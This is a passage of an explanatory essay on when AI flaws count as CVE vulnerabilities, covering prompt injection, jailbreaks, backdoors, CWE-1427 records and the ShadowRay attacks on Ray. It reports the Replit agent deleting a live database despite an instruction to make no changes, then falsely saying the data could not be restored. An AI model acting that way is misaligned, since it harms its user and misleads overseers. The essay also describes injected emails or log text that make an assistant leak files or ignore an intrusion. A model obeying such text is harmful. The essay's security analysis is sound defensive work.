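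The policy that PyTorch shipped with version 2.6.0 more cautiously calls the restricted mode secure "to our knowledge". The mode still received another CVE. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a malicious file that can corrupt memory in that mode and potentially run code. Even a hedged promise can apparently be enough to make a failure a vulnerability.

This gives makers an incentive to promise less, since fewer promises can mean fewer vulnerabilities. But the definition also covers implicit policies, so a maker can't remove a protection that customers reasonably take for granted just by leaving it out of the manual. The CVE Program offers no method for establishing what an implicit policy contains, so a triage team has to look for evidence. For the mail assistant, an advertisement promising that files stay private would support the finders' case, while a prominent warning that the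 assistant may follow instructions in incoming mail would support the maker's.

### Getting past an imperfect filter

Spam filters miss some spam, and people don't report each miss as a vulnerability. Under Rule 4.1.6, bypassing such an "inherently imperfect" detection technique shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

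The rule matters for AI products because many of their safeguards are filters of this kind. The tests of Fable 5.1 showed that a persistent attacker can get past even a filter that stops most attempts. One more wording that gets past such a filter would not normally be a vulnerability in it.

Even if a filter bypass is not itself a vulnerability, it could reveal one in the product behind the filter. If an outsider's email gets past a filter and the assistant then sends out a private file, the maker can use rule 4.1.6 to dismiss the bypass but not the leak. The triage team should judge the leak as if there had been no filter.

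Rapid7's *CVE-2026-60086* may be an example of the exception for faulty implementations. It concerns PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents. Before version 4.6.78, PraisonAI's defence against prompt injection blocked only inputs it classed as critical threats, which had to match at least three families of detectors at once. It let inputs it classed as high threats through to the model, which looks more like a mistake than an unavoidable imperfection, although the maker could have defended this as a choice of threshold, since a stricter filter also blocks more harmless text.

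### A deleted database and no attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that provides online programming tools. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

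The deletion clearly meets two of the premises. It harmed both integrity and availability, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and said it should never be possible. That is a clear statement of policy, although he made it after the incident.

Lemkin's loss is hard to describe as exploitation because nobody attacked anything. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "AI security incident" for incidents caused by attacks, while the broader term "AI incident" requires only harm. By those definitions, his loss was an AI incident but not a security incident.

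The deletion could still have exposed a vulnerability, because the CVE definition covers weaknesses that someone can exploit, even if no one has. The weakness here was that an agent developing an application could reach the application's live data. If an outsider could put text where the agent would read it, such as in a web page or a shared file, they might be able to cause the same deletion on purpose. If only Lemkin could influence the agent, the deletion was a reliability failure, however serious.

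A team that receives a report like this should therefore try to reproduce the damage from an attacker's position before closing it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects customers against both accidents and attacks.

### Whether harmful text is a security impact

A jailbreak satisfies the exploitation premise, and it often breaks an explicit rule too, since makers publish what their models shouldn't produce. Impact is harder to find. A user who gets a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon hasn't read anyone's private data, altered anyone's files or interrupted the service.

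A definition that counts every provoked error as a security flaw isn't much use for triage, which is the problem with arguing that the jailbreak damages integrity. Bieringer and colleagues classify *evasion attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with an input to change a model's output, as attacks on the model's integrity. That description fits a jailbreak, but it also fits a trick question that gets a chatbot to make an arithmetic mistake.

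Under the loose reading of rule 4.1.2, breaking a content rule could count as the impact only if that rule is a *security* policy. A ban on weapon instructions is more naturally called a content policy, because it governs what the product writes, not who may read or change what. Training a model to refuse is also inherently imperfect, so a jailbreak resembles getting past a filter. For these reasons, an ordinary jailbreak isn't a vulnerability under the CVE definition, though it may still be dangerous enough to report through a vendor's safety programme.

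A finding that exposes only text can still be a vulnerability if the text contains something the reader shouldn't have. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track their work. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. The flaw scored 6.4, or Medium, under CVSS 3.1. As with a jailbreak, the attacker would get text, but this text belonged to someone else and GitLab had promised to keep it private.

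Text can also have an impact through whatever relies on it. An attacker who controls a model's answer can run code if a program executes that answer, or get a payment approved if a bank uses the answer to make that decision. A triage team should check where the output goes before deciding that it is only text.

### Doubtful cases and changing expectations

What counts as a vulnerability can change while the product stays the same. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities as technology and attitudes change. For example, faster computers have made some encryption methods insecure. Attitudes towards unencrypted protocols have also changed, so a router that exposes its administrator's password by using one can now be considered vulnerable, even though engineers might once have accepted this as normal.

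Expectations about agents may move in the same direction. Customers who are new to mail assistants may not know what to expect from them. If most products start keeping strangers' text away from private files, customers will reasonably assume that all of them do, and a maker will find it harder to deny having an implicit policy of doing the same.

Two other rules favour assigning identifiers to AI flaws. Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rule's examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. A presentation at a CVE Program (2024) workshop summed up the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign an identifier, so that people have a name for the issue while they discuss it.

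Rule 4.4.3 makes sense if an identifier is only a name. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem and that a longer list isn't a catastrophe. But each new record makes work for someone, and participants at the same forum complained of sharply rising workloads. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is stricter with AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Under the pilot, these companies should not assign an identifier to a flaw that is reachable only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security.

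A real vulnerability may also have no CVE. CNAs should not assign identifiers to flaws that nobody expects to make public, or to flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as an assistant that a bank built for its own staff. The lack of a CVE therefore does not show that a product is sound.

The mail assistant attack requires both a model that obeys the email and an assistant that fetches the address. Rule 4.1.10 favours assigning one identifier, since it treats conditions that depend on each other as a single vulnerability. A CNA might assign two if the maker could fix each part independently, but should assign only one if it isn't sure.

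### Whether a model can have a CVE

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models, because a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three groups. It would assign CVEs to flaws in the software around the model, handle supply-chain tampering through supply-chain checks, and leave application developers to limit the effects of statistical behaviour such as memorising training data.

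NVIDIA proposes that anyone considering a CVE for a model ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Any model can leak some information about its training data if an attacker can query it without limits, so a CVE for such a leak in one model would only repeat a general fact about machine learning.

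NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field. The database runs the commands correctly, and the fault is in the application that passed them on. Similarly, a model that responds to a malicious prompt is working as trained, and the application should have controlled access or caught the prompt.

The one exception is a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE, because users can identify and remove the specific poisoned file.

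NVIDIA also makes frameworks, so its position doesn't simply protect its own products. Yonatan Keller of the security company Zafran mentions in *No CVE, no problem?* that NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs models for other applications, has received ordinary CVEs and patches.

The CVE Program's Board held a workshop in 2024 at which participants applied a draft of the new rules to examples of AI "vulnerabilities". According to the minutes that the CVE Program (2024) published in April, the participants saw no reason not to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities in large language models. This counters the claim that models are the wrong kind of thing to have a CVE, but it doesn't show how many findings would qualify.

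The rules provide a better reply. NVIDIA describes a vulnerability as the violation of a "guarantee", but the rules' definition also covers violations of implicit policies. NVIDIA also treats CVEs as a way to track fixable weaknesses, but under the rules, CNAs should assign them even for products that will never receive another fix. Users can still isolate such a product or stop using it, and they could do the same with a model. The rules also allow a CNA to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, and they don't exclude models. So NVIDIA's exception for backdoors is an ordinary application of the rules.

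The SQL comparison is also weaker than it looks. Application developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. Language models offer no such separation, so application developers can limit the damage but can't fully prevent the attack. It seems unfair to assign the whole flaw to the application when only the model's developer can reduce the model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

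NVIDIA's question about specificity is harder to answer. Bieringer and colleagues, who want better reporting of AI flaws, agree that attacks on AI generally don't depend on the model. They conclude that the current CVE system is inadequate for AI security and propose an independent body to oversee reports. They also point out that companies often keep their models and data confidential, so outsiders have difficulty verifying flaws.

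In the Gray Swan tests, however, attacks succeeded far more often against other companies' models than against Fable 5.1. An operator could use that information to choose a safer model. But a CNA would have to decide what success rate makes a general tendency count as a flaw in one model, and the rules don't set a threshold.

NVIDIA is therefore probably right about most findings, but not about models as a class. A backdoor, or a flaw that appears in one version of a model and disappears in the next, can meet the definition just as a bug in a framework can. The people who found the mail assistant attack can avoid the argument by reporting the assistant rather than the model, since the assistant opened the file and fetched the address.

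### How many CVEs concern AI

Few published CVEs involve AI. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed a category and others criticised the choice.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
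| Adversarial AI, or attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore concern familiar kinds of flaw in software for building and running models, like the PyTorch cases. Records of adversarial attacks have become more common since 2024. Maugeri also matched them to NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning and found few records for some categories.

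The smaller figure is sensitive to labelling errors. If the system had wrongly labelled one in 200 unrelated records as adversarial AI, those mistakes would account for nearly the whole category.

The study also doesn't show whether NVIDIA is right. Its numbers fit the view that most real flaws lie outside the model, but they would look much the same if CNAs were rejecting reports about models, or if researchers weren't submitting them because many AI vendors have no channel for reports.

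### Guidance still in draft

The CVE AI Working Group has been trying since 2024 to work out which AI flaws should receive identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for August list some of the group's early questions, such as whether it is a vulnerability if an AI product gives poor answers, or if a company applies a model trained on medical conditions to business problems and gets bad results. Under the CVE definition, neither seems to be a vulnerability unless an attacker can exploit the poor output to break a security policy.

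The group also asked the more practical question of how to record the affected versions of a service that may change every day. By the time a CNA publishes a record, the version the researcher attacked may no longer exist, and customers usually can't check which version they were using.

Keller reports that the group distinguished early on between prompt injections that only get past detection, which generally shouldn't receive a CVE, and those that expose personal data or create another classic weakness, which can receive one.

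Progress on the guidance has been slow. In May, the CVE Program (2025) reported that a working draft was in circulation. In October, the group presented a draft playbook to the Board, covering prompt injection and flaws in the way software loads model files. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position but allows exceptions. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

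No final version seems to have appeared since. The changes listed in the August 2026 rules include a clarification of the rule on imperfect filters, but nothing specific to AI. The July 2026 forum was about the large number of bugs that AI tools are finding in other software, which may now be more urgent for the people who would have to finish the playbook.

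## Whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

Even if the mail assistant's maker accepts that the leak broke a promise to customers, its engineers still have to decide which part of the product is flawed. It could be the model, which followed an outsider's text, the assistant, which fetches any address the model writes, or the permissions that let the assistant open the file. Specialists disagree about whether following planted text is a vulnerability in the model at all. Their answers affect how many flaws are counted in a product and who gets paid for finding them.

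### Blaming what the injection lets an attacker do

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, a post from November 2025, the bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argues that injection is usually only a delivery mechanism, and he estimates that this is true around 95% of the time. He reasons that the root cause of a flaw is whatever the maker can change to stop the harm, and that makers often can't stop a model from following planted text but can limit what happens when it does.

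In Thacker's example, an application lets people chat with their email. An attacker's email tells the model to summarise the inbox, including a login code, and the summary can then leak in several ways. The model can put it in the URL of an image, which the victim's browser loads automatically. It can also email the summary to the attacker or fetch a URL that contains it. The attacker's text is nearly the same in each case, but the fixes differ. The developer can block images from unknown sites, require approval for outgoing mail, or let the model fetch only URLs that the user supplied, but each fix leaves the other leaks open.

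OWASP's 2026 list also treats prompt injection and excessive agency (agents with too much power) as separate problems. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks two places below prompt injection.

Thacker makes an exception for products that rely entirely on the model's judgement, where he would call the injection itself a vulnerability. Suppose a model reads a company's security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker writes text into the logs that makes the model ignore a real intrusion. Thacker thinks only a person checking everything could prevent this, which would defeat the purpose of the product. He may be overstating the difficulty, since ordinary detection rules running alongside the model would still catch some intrusions.

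The exception also changes his argument, because he calls injection a vulnerability in the log-reading product, where it is hardest to repair. He therefore can't rule out a flaw as a vulnerability just because nobody can repair it. His real test seems to be whether another part of the product could have stopped the harm.

### Calling it a trade-off

mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an April 2025 post by the security researcher Michael Bargury, treats injection as the result of a design choice. Anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do for an attacker who takes control of it, so each vendor has to choose between power and risk. Blocking one prompt does little, because researchers often find another the same day, and calling the problem "fixed" gives defenders false comfort.

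Bargury therefore objects when vendors ask researchers to report every successful injection privately. He would treat injections like malware, which defenders identify publicly as soon as they can, and use vulnerability disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture. But defenders usually share malware as a hash, a fingerprint that can't infect anyone, while a published injection is a working attack that anyone can copy. Private reporting also seems to have served customers well with EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed before publishing the CVE record, although Bargury might count EchoLeak as an architectural flaw.

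Another option is to call injection a weakness and keep it off lists of vulnerabilities. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in *Unpacking Prompt Injection* (Williams, 2026), similarly calls it an inherent property of the models and not a bug. If a security team records the same unfixable item against every product that uses a model, the team will learn to ignore that item, and perhaps others on the list. This is a good reason to manage the list differently, but it doesn't show that injection isn't a vulnerability.

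In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Daniel Miessler (2025) replied to Thacker that a flaw is still a vulnerability even if we have to accept it. He gives the example of the Pope, who is vulnerable when he walks among thousands of people, even though his role requires it. The CVE Program's rules support Miessler, since they recommend assigning identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

But "vulnerability" has a broader meaning in this example than a triage team can use. Standing near a crowd increases the Pope's risk, but a bug bounty programme could do little with a report of it. Miessler accepts that bounty reports should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact. He wants a company's own security engineers to use the broader sense because they have to think about the risk to the whole system.

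Miessler also worries that people who call injection inherent will stop looking for better designs. That doesn't seem to have happened so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem but describes lively research into reducing it.

### How far the SQL injection comparison holds

Miessler's main argument is that prompt injection should be called a vulnerability for consistency with SQL injection. Everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, and he says this is because the database can't distinguish commands from user-supplied data. Language models can't distinguish them either.

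Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and the developer builds each database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types the punctuation that ends the name, followed by a command, can get the database to run that command too. With a *parameterised query*, the developer instead sends the command with a gap where the name belongs and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a name to look up. This works for every input, so the developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will write.

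Current language models have no such gap, because they receive everything as one sequence of text. A developer can put markers around the email and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them, but the markers and the warning are only more text. Training makes the model more likely to respect them but doesn't guarantee it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, David C concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection. He prefers to compare a model to a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The mail assistant fits this description because it uses the user's permission to open a file on behalf of an outsider who lacks it. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it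 check who is asking, but David C calls a model "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably tell who is asking.

Miessler concedes in a note that prompt injection is much worse in this respect, because human language has no equivalent of parameterised queries. The concession weakens his argument from consistency. NVIDIA draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. It blames the application rather than the model, which is close to Thacker's position.

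David C doesn't go as far as Thacker and still calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability. He worries that developers who know SQL injection will expect a complete fix and build products that are unsafe without one. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most applications.

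### What CWE-1427 records

MITRE added *CWE-1427* to its catalogue of weaknesses in November 2024. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directions. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative term but notes that it describes an attack, and that other weaknesses can also make this attack possible.

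That distinction resolves part of the dispute. In the mail assistant case, the outsider's email is the attack, and the product's failure to separate that email from its own instructions is a weakness. Thacker and Miessler could both accept this description, and would then disagree mainly about which part of the product to name in a report.

CWE-1427 fits indirect injection less well than direct injection. MITRE warns that the root cause may be a different weakness if a product builds prompts from third-party material it shouldn't have trusted. One alternative for the mail assistant is CWE-1426, which covers products that don't adequately check a model's output against their security policy. That label fits quite well because the assistant fetches whatever address the model writes.

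MITRE's advice on fixing prompt injection is also too optimistic for a mail assistant. MITRE rates the effectiveness of cleaning up user input as High. In its example, an application expects two catalogue numbers, and an attacker adds a request for a poem about parrots. Code can block that request by rejecting anything that isn't a catalogue number. A mail assistant can't use such a strict filter because it has to accept emails written in ordinary sentences.

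GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, the leak of a private issue, shows that a maker can fix a product even if nobody can fix prompt injection in general. GitLab (2025) assigned the identifier itself, cited CWE-1427, and fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. It had reserved the identifier in April 2024, seven months before CWE-1427 appeared, so it didn't need a category for prompt injection to take the leak seriously. GitLab restricts access to the bounty report and its own issue about the flaw, so outsiders can't check what it changed. It probably blocked the model's access to the private issue, since no known fix makes a model resist every injection.

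In early December 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 32 CVE records that cite CWE-1427. At least one seems to cite it by mistake, since it concerns how an IBM operating system loads code and has no apparent connection to language models. IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers programs that search for code in places an attacker can control.

The records also give different causes. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a record for the programming tool Windsurf that describes only the injection, in which Windsurf follows instructions hidden in a file's name. The security company VulnCheck attributes a flaw in the agent LangAlpha to tools that run code without a list of permitted commands or a person's approval. Amazon cites both CWE-1427 and operating-system command injection for its Kiro Web programming service,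 which attackers could exploit when it ran certain models. Citing both is sensible because it records how the attack starts and where it does damage.

### Whether ten injections are ten findings

Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs should give separate identifiers to flaws that are "independently fixable". Under the program's older counting rules, a flaw passes this test if the maker could write a fix for that flaw alone, whether or not it chooses to. One common sign that flaws are independently fixable is that they affect different versions of the product.

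| What researchers report | What would stop it | Number of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Ten differently worded emails that all leak data through the web fetch | Restricting the fetch | One |
| One email that can leak data through an image, a sent message or the web fetch | A separate restriction on each route | Three |
| The same leak in ten products that use one model | A change to each product, if the model can be used safely | Ten, or one if no safe use exists |

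Getting past an imperfect filter with a new wording generally doesn't count as a vulnerability. Without this rule, a researcher could count the ten wordings as ten independently fixable flaws, since the maker might block each with its own filter. A script could then generate thousands of such "vulnerabilities" in an afternoon.

If a maker had a model that ignored the email, it would have a good argument for counting one finding, because all three routes depend on the same injection. Without such a model, it has to restrict each route separately, so three findings describe the work better. Salesforce counted in a similar way in November 2025, when it published two records on the same day for one programming tool. GCVE lists both, and both cite CWE-1427. One flaw allowed code injection and the other let an attacker change configuration files, and Salesforce fixed them in different versions.

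The number of CVE identifiers for the ten products depends on rule 4.2.14, which covers flaws that a product has because it uses another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely needs its own identifier. CNAs should also assign separate identifiers when they aren't sure whether a secure way exists. If there isn't one, a single identifier covers all the products. Someone who thinks no product can safely give a model strangers' text should therefore favour one identifier for every product that uses that model, which wouldn't help customers choose between those products. Thacker's view leads to separate identifiers, because each maker can limit what a hijacked model does.

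### What a researcher is paid for

Thacker complains that some bounty programmes treat reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, even when the bugs need different fixes. He says this has cost him and his friends money, but doesn't say how much. Microsoft's Copilot programme, for example, pays $12,000 for a complete report of a Critical information disclosure, so three such leaks would earn $36,000 as separate findings and $12,000 as one.

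Researchers therefore have a reason to split findings, and vendors to merge them. Counting findings by the repairs they need limits both practices. It also protects customers, because a team that dismisses the web-fetch report as a duplicate of the image report may block the images but leave web fetches open. Thacker advises researchers to name the actual bug in the title, as in "Data Exfiltration via Dynamic Image Rendering".

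### What the severity level describes

An injection has no fixed severity of its own. MITRE's attacker gets a poem about a parrot, while others get control of a computer. These four records all cite CWE-1427:

| Product | What an attacker could do | CVSS 3.1 score from the CNA |
|---|---|---|
| LangAlpha | Run code and steal stored secrets | 8.8 (High) |
| GitLab | Read a private issue | 6.4 (Medium) |
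| REMS, a monitoring tool | Read the hidden system prompt | 4.3 (Medium) |
| Vikunja, a task manager | Make a programming agent alter files or run commands | 3.7 (Low) |

The scores mostly reflect what the attacker gains, but the Vikunja score is surprisingly low. VulnCheck, which scored both Vikunja and LangAlpha, had good reason to treat the Vikunja attack as harder, since the attacker needs permission to edit a project. But it also rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity as Low, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker running commands on a developer's machine. The REMS record would probably not exist if Microsoft had made the product, because Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

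People can agree on a flaw's effect and still dispute its score. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) gives the GitLab flaw 5.7. GitLab had rated attack complexity and integrity loss as High, while the database lists Low complexity and no integrity loss. The public description mentions only reading an issue, which supports the database on integrity, although GitLab may know of effects it hasn't published.

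### Naming the flaw in the mail assistant

The people who found the mail assistant attack could name the injection, the file access or the unrestricted web fetch as the flaw. If they name the injection, the maker may close the report as a known limitation of language models or as a duplicate of another injection. It might also add a warning to the system prompt, which Thacker says helps but attackers can usually get around.

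The file access is a better candidate, because an assistant asked only to summarise an inbox doesn't need to open other files. Restricting it would protect the payroll file, but the outsider could still get the assistant to send out the emails in the inbox, including any login codes.

Restricting the web fetch is the best choice. If the assistant fetches only addresses that the user supplied, no files or emails can leave by that route, however the outsider words the message. The finders should still submit one finding, because the attack they reported needs both the file access and the fetch. If they discover that the assistant's summaries also load images from an outsider's server, they should report that separately.

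The finders can then add the attack route to their title, as in "Outsider can read a user's private files through the assistant's web fetch". The maker can still reply that customers asked for an assistant that fetches web pages.

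## When the maker says it works as designed

Even if customers asked for a mail assistant that fetches web pages, the leak may still exploit a vulnerability, because a maker can break its own security policy with a feature it built on purpose.

A *design decision with security consequences* is behaviour the maker intended and keeps, which an attacker can nevertheless use to do harm. A leak through the mail assistant's web fetch could also have other causes:

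| Kind of finding | How it could arise in the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Coding error | The maker meant the assistant to fetch only addresses the user supplied, but a mistake in the check lets others through |
| Insecure default | The assistant can ask the user before each fetch, but the maker ships it with that setting off |
| Misconfiguration | The maker ships the setting on, and an administrator turns it off despite a clear warning |
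| Design decision | The maker built the assistant to fetch without asking and means to keep it that way |

The outsider gets the same file whatever the cause. Makers argue least about coding errors, where they agree that the product didn't work as intended, and most about insecure defaults, which are usually design decisions too. Someone at the company chose how the product would behave when first installed, so a default can be insecure even if it is "by design".

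### Ray runs jobs without a login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a *cluster*, a group of computers that work together. Users can submit any program as a job, and Ray runs it on the cluster. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says its users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI.

On 28 August 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox told Anyscale that Ray didn't require a login by default. Bishop Fox (2023) published the finding in November and explained that anyone who could connect to Ray's dashboard could submit a job and so run commands on every machine in the cluster. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, an attacker could also try to steal credentials with wide powers over the customer's virtual machines and storage. Ray's documentation described an optional mode that checked certificates, but even in that mode an administrator couldn't give one user fewer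 permissions than another.

Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, reported the problem through a bounty platform at about the same time. The platform closed the reports because Anyscale said the behaviour was by design.

MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), includes a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8 from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The attack works over a network, needs no account or help from a user, and gives the attacker complete control. A rater who assumed that only machines on a private network could reach the cluster might change Attack Vector to Adjacent, which would lower the score to 8.8. A score of 8.8 is still High, so the dispute has little to do with severity.

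### Anyscale's case

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run whatever code people send it, so its security boundary lies outside the cluster and customers must keep untrusted machines from connecting. By this reasoning, anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the boundary and gains no new power by submitting a job.

Anyscale applied this reasoning even to flaws it agreed to fix. In another of the CVEs, malformed web requests could run code. Anyscale called this a bug but not a vulnerability, because anyone who could send such a request could have submitted the same code as a job.

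The company had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it too much and leave their clusters badly protected. That worry was reasonable. With the login it eventually built, every user of a cluster shares one token, which never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted over ordinary web connections. Ray's documentation still warns users not to put a cluster directly on the internet without encryption.

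Anyscale's position was not unusual. PyTorch also expects users to isolate its tools for spreading work across computers. Anyscale accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of protection.

The argument depends on customers knowing where the boundary is. According to Bishop Fox, Anyscale updated its documentation after the disclosure to warn about exposing Ray without other controls, so earlier users may have had a weaker warning. Oligo Security found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, encouraged people to make the dashboard available on all of a machine's network connections. A customer who followed that guide could end up with the exposure that Anyscale warned against.

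### How the "disputed" tag hid the flaw

The CVE record for Ray is tagged "disputed", and a note gives the vendor's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray isn't intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. The tag is supposed to let readers see both sides, and doesn't mean that the CVE Program agrees with the vendor. Members of the program must show the tag and the note whenever they display the record.

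Many customers saw neither side of the dispute. Oligo reported in March 2024 that many scanning tools skipped disputed records and that Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database didn't list the flaw at all. Oligo sells an alternative to such scanners, so it benefits when they look bad, but anyone could check whether the database had an entry. The database now has one, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which marks the flaw as disputed.

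A team that did find the official record could still misunderstand it. CISA's data classifies the weakness as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send web requests for them, but that describes a different Ray flaw. The mistake probably arose because Bishop Fox originally swapped the two flaws' identifiers, which it corrected on 4 December 2023. CISA's data also lists only a proof of concept for the Ray attack, although the assessment is dated three days after Oligo reported real attacks.

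### The attacks on Ray clusters

Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay. The earliest evidence it found was from 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and more than two months before the flaw became public. The attackers used the clusters' expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole password hashes and had access to database passwords and to keys for services such as OpenAI, Slack and Stripe.

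The number of victims is uncertain. Oligo wrote that attackers had compromised thousands of servers, but TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports that Oligo's researchers observed around 500 exposed internet addresses. Both figures could be right, since one address can lead to a cluster of many machines.

Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. This is weak evidence about Ray's users in general, because Anyscale's hosted service already had a login and the attacks affected people who ran the free software themselves. The company released a tool for those users that checks whether outsiders can reach Ray's ports. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022 New Verification Tooling Available* describes the attacked clusters as misconfigured.

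*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes further attacks, in a campaign that may have started in September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs to exposed dashboards and used Ray's own scheduling features to install mining software on every machine in a cluster. They then used Ray to spread to other clusters. They took only about 60% of the processing power to avoid notice, and also shut down rival criminals' miners. GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their software on 5 November 2025, but five days later they were operating from GitHub.

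Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count included decoys set up to attract attackers, and the researchers had confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. But if even a small share were real, unprotected clusters, thousands of customers had misunderstood or ignored Anyscale's boundary.

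### An optional login and a rejected CVE

Anyscale added token login to Ray in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) announced for the company that the login would be "opt-out", which normally means on by default, but Ray shipped with it off.

On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck gave this default its own identifier, CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* scores it 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. VulnCheck withdrew the identifier six days later at MITRE's request. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351*, it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and also conflicted with the 2023 record.

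The conflict would have been enough reason to withdraw a second identifier for much the same problem. The reference to the vendor's security model also lets the maker's view of the boundary decide the case. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 record, which remains published with a neutral tag.

Version 2.52.0 also fixed a flaw that Anyscale did accept as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593. Ray had a check meant to stop web pages from submitting jobs to a copy running on a developer's laptop, but it was easy to get around. If the developer visited a malicious page, an attacker could run commands on the laptop. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*).

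In both cases a stranger runs a job without logging in. Anyscale accepted the laptop attack as a vulnerability because it had tried to keep web pages out and the protection failed, as happened with PyTorch's restricted loading mode. The attack also weakens Anyscale's original argument. A developer could be at risk without exposing Ray to the internet, and Saglam writes that a token would have stopped the attack.

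The login was still optional in August 2026. Version 2.59 has since turned it on for most local clusters, although one of the usual ways of starting a cluster only gives a warning if no token exists. According to Ray's development documentation, version 2.61 turns it on for all clusters. From that version on, a machine without the right token can't join a cluster that uses the login, so customers have to distribute tokens before they upgrade. This gave Anyscale a practical reason not to change the default immediately, but it took more than two years after Bishop Fox's report to offer even the optional login.

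### Ray under the rules on insecure defaults

Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program warns that this judgement may cause more disputes than others, and it added guidance in the August 2026 revision. Rule changes don't apply to existing records, so the earlier decisions about Ray can't be reopened under the new guidance, but it shows how a CNA might judge a similar product now.

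| Sub-rule | What the CNA decides | How it applies to Ray without a login |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3.2: the default causes surprising or under-documented behaviour | Should be a vulnerability | Anyscale documented the need for isolation, but experts Oligo spoke to didn't know about the job feature |
| 4.1.3.3: the default enables direct exploitation | Should be a vulnerability | Anyone who reaches the dashboard can run code |
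| 4.1.3.4: the default is consistently well documented and widely known | May not be a vulnerability | Anyscale warned users, but an official guide encouraged exposure |
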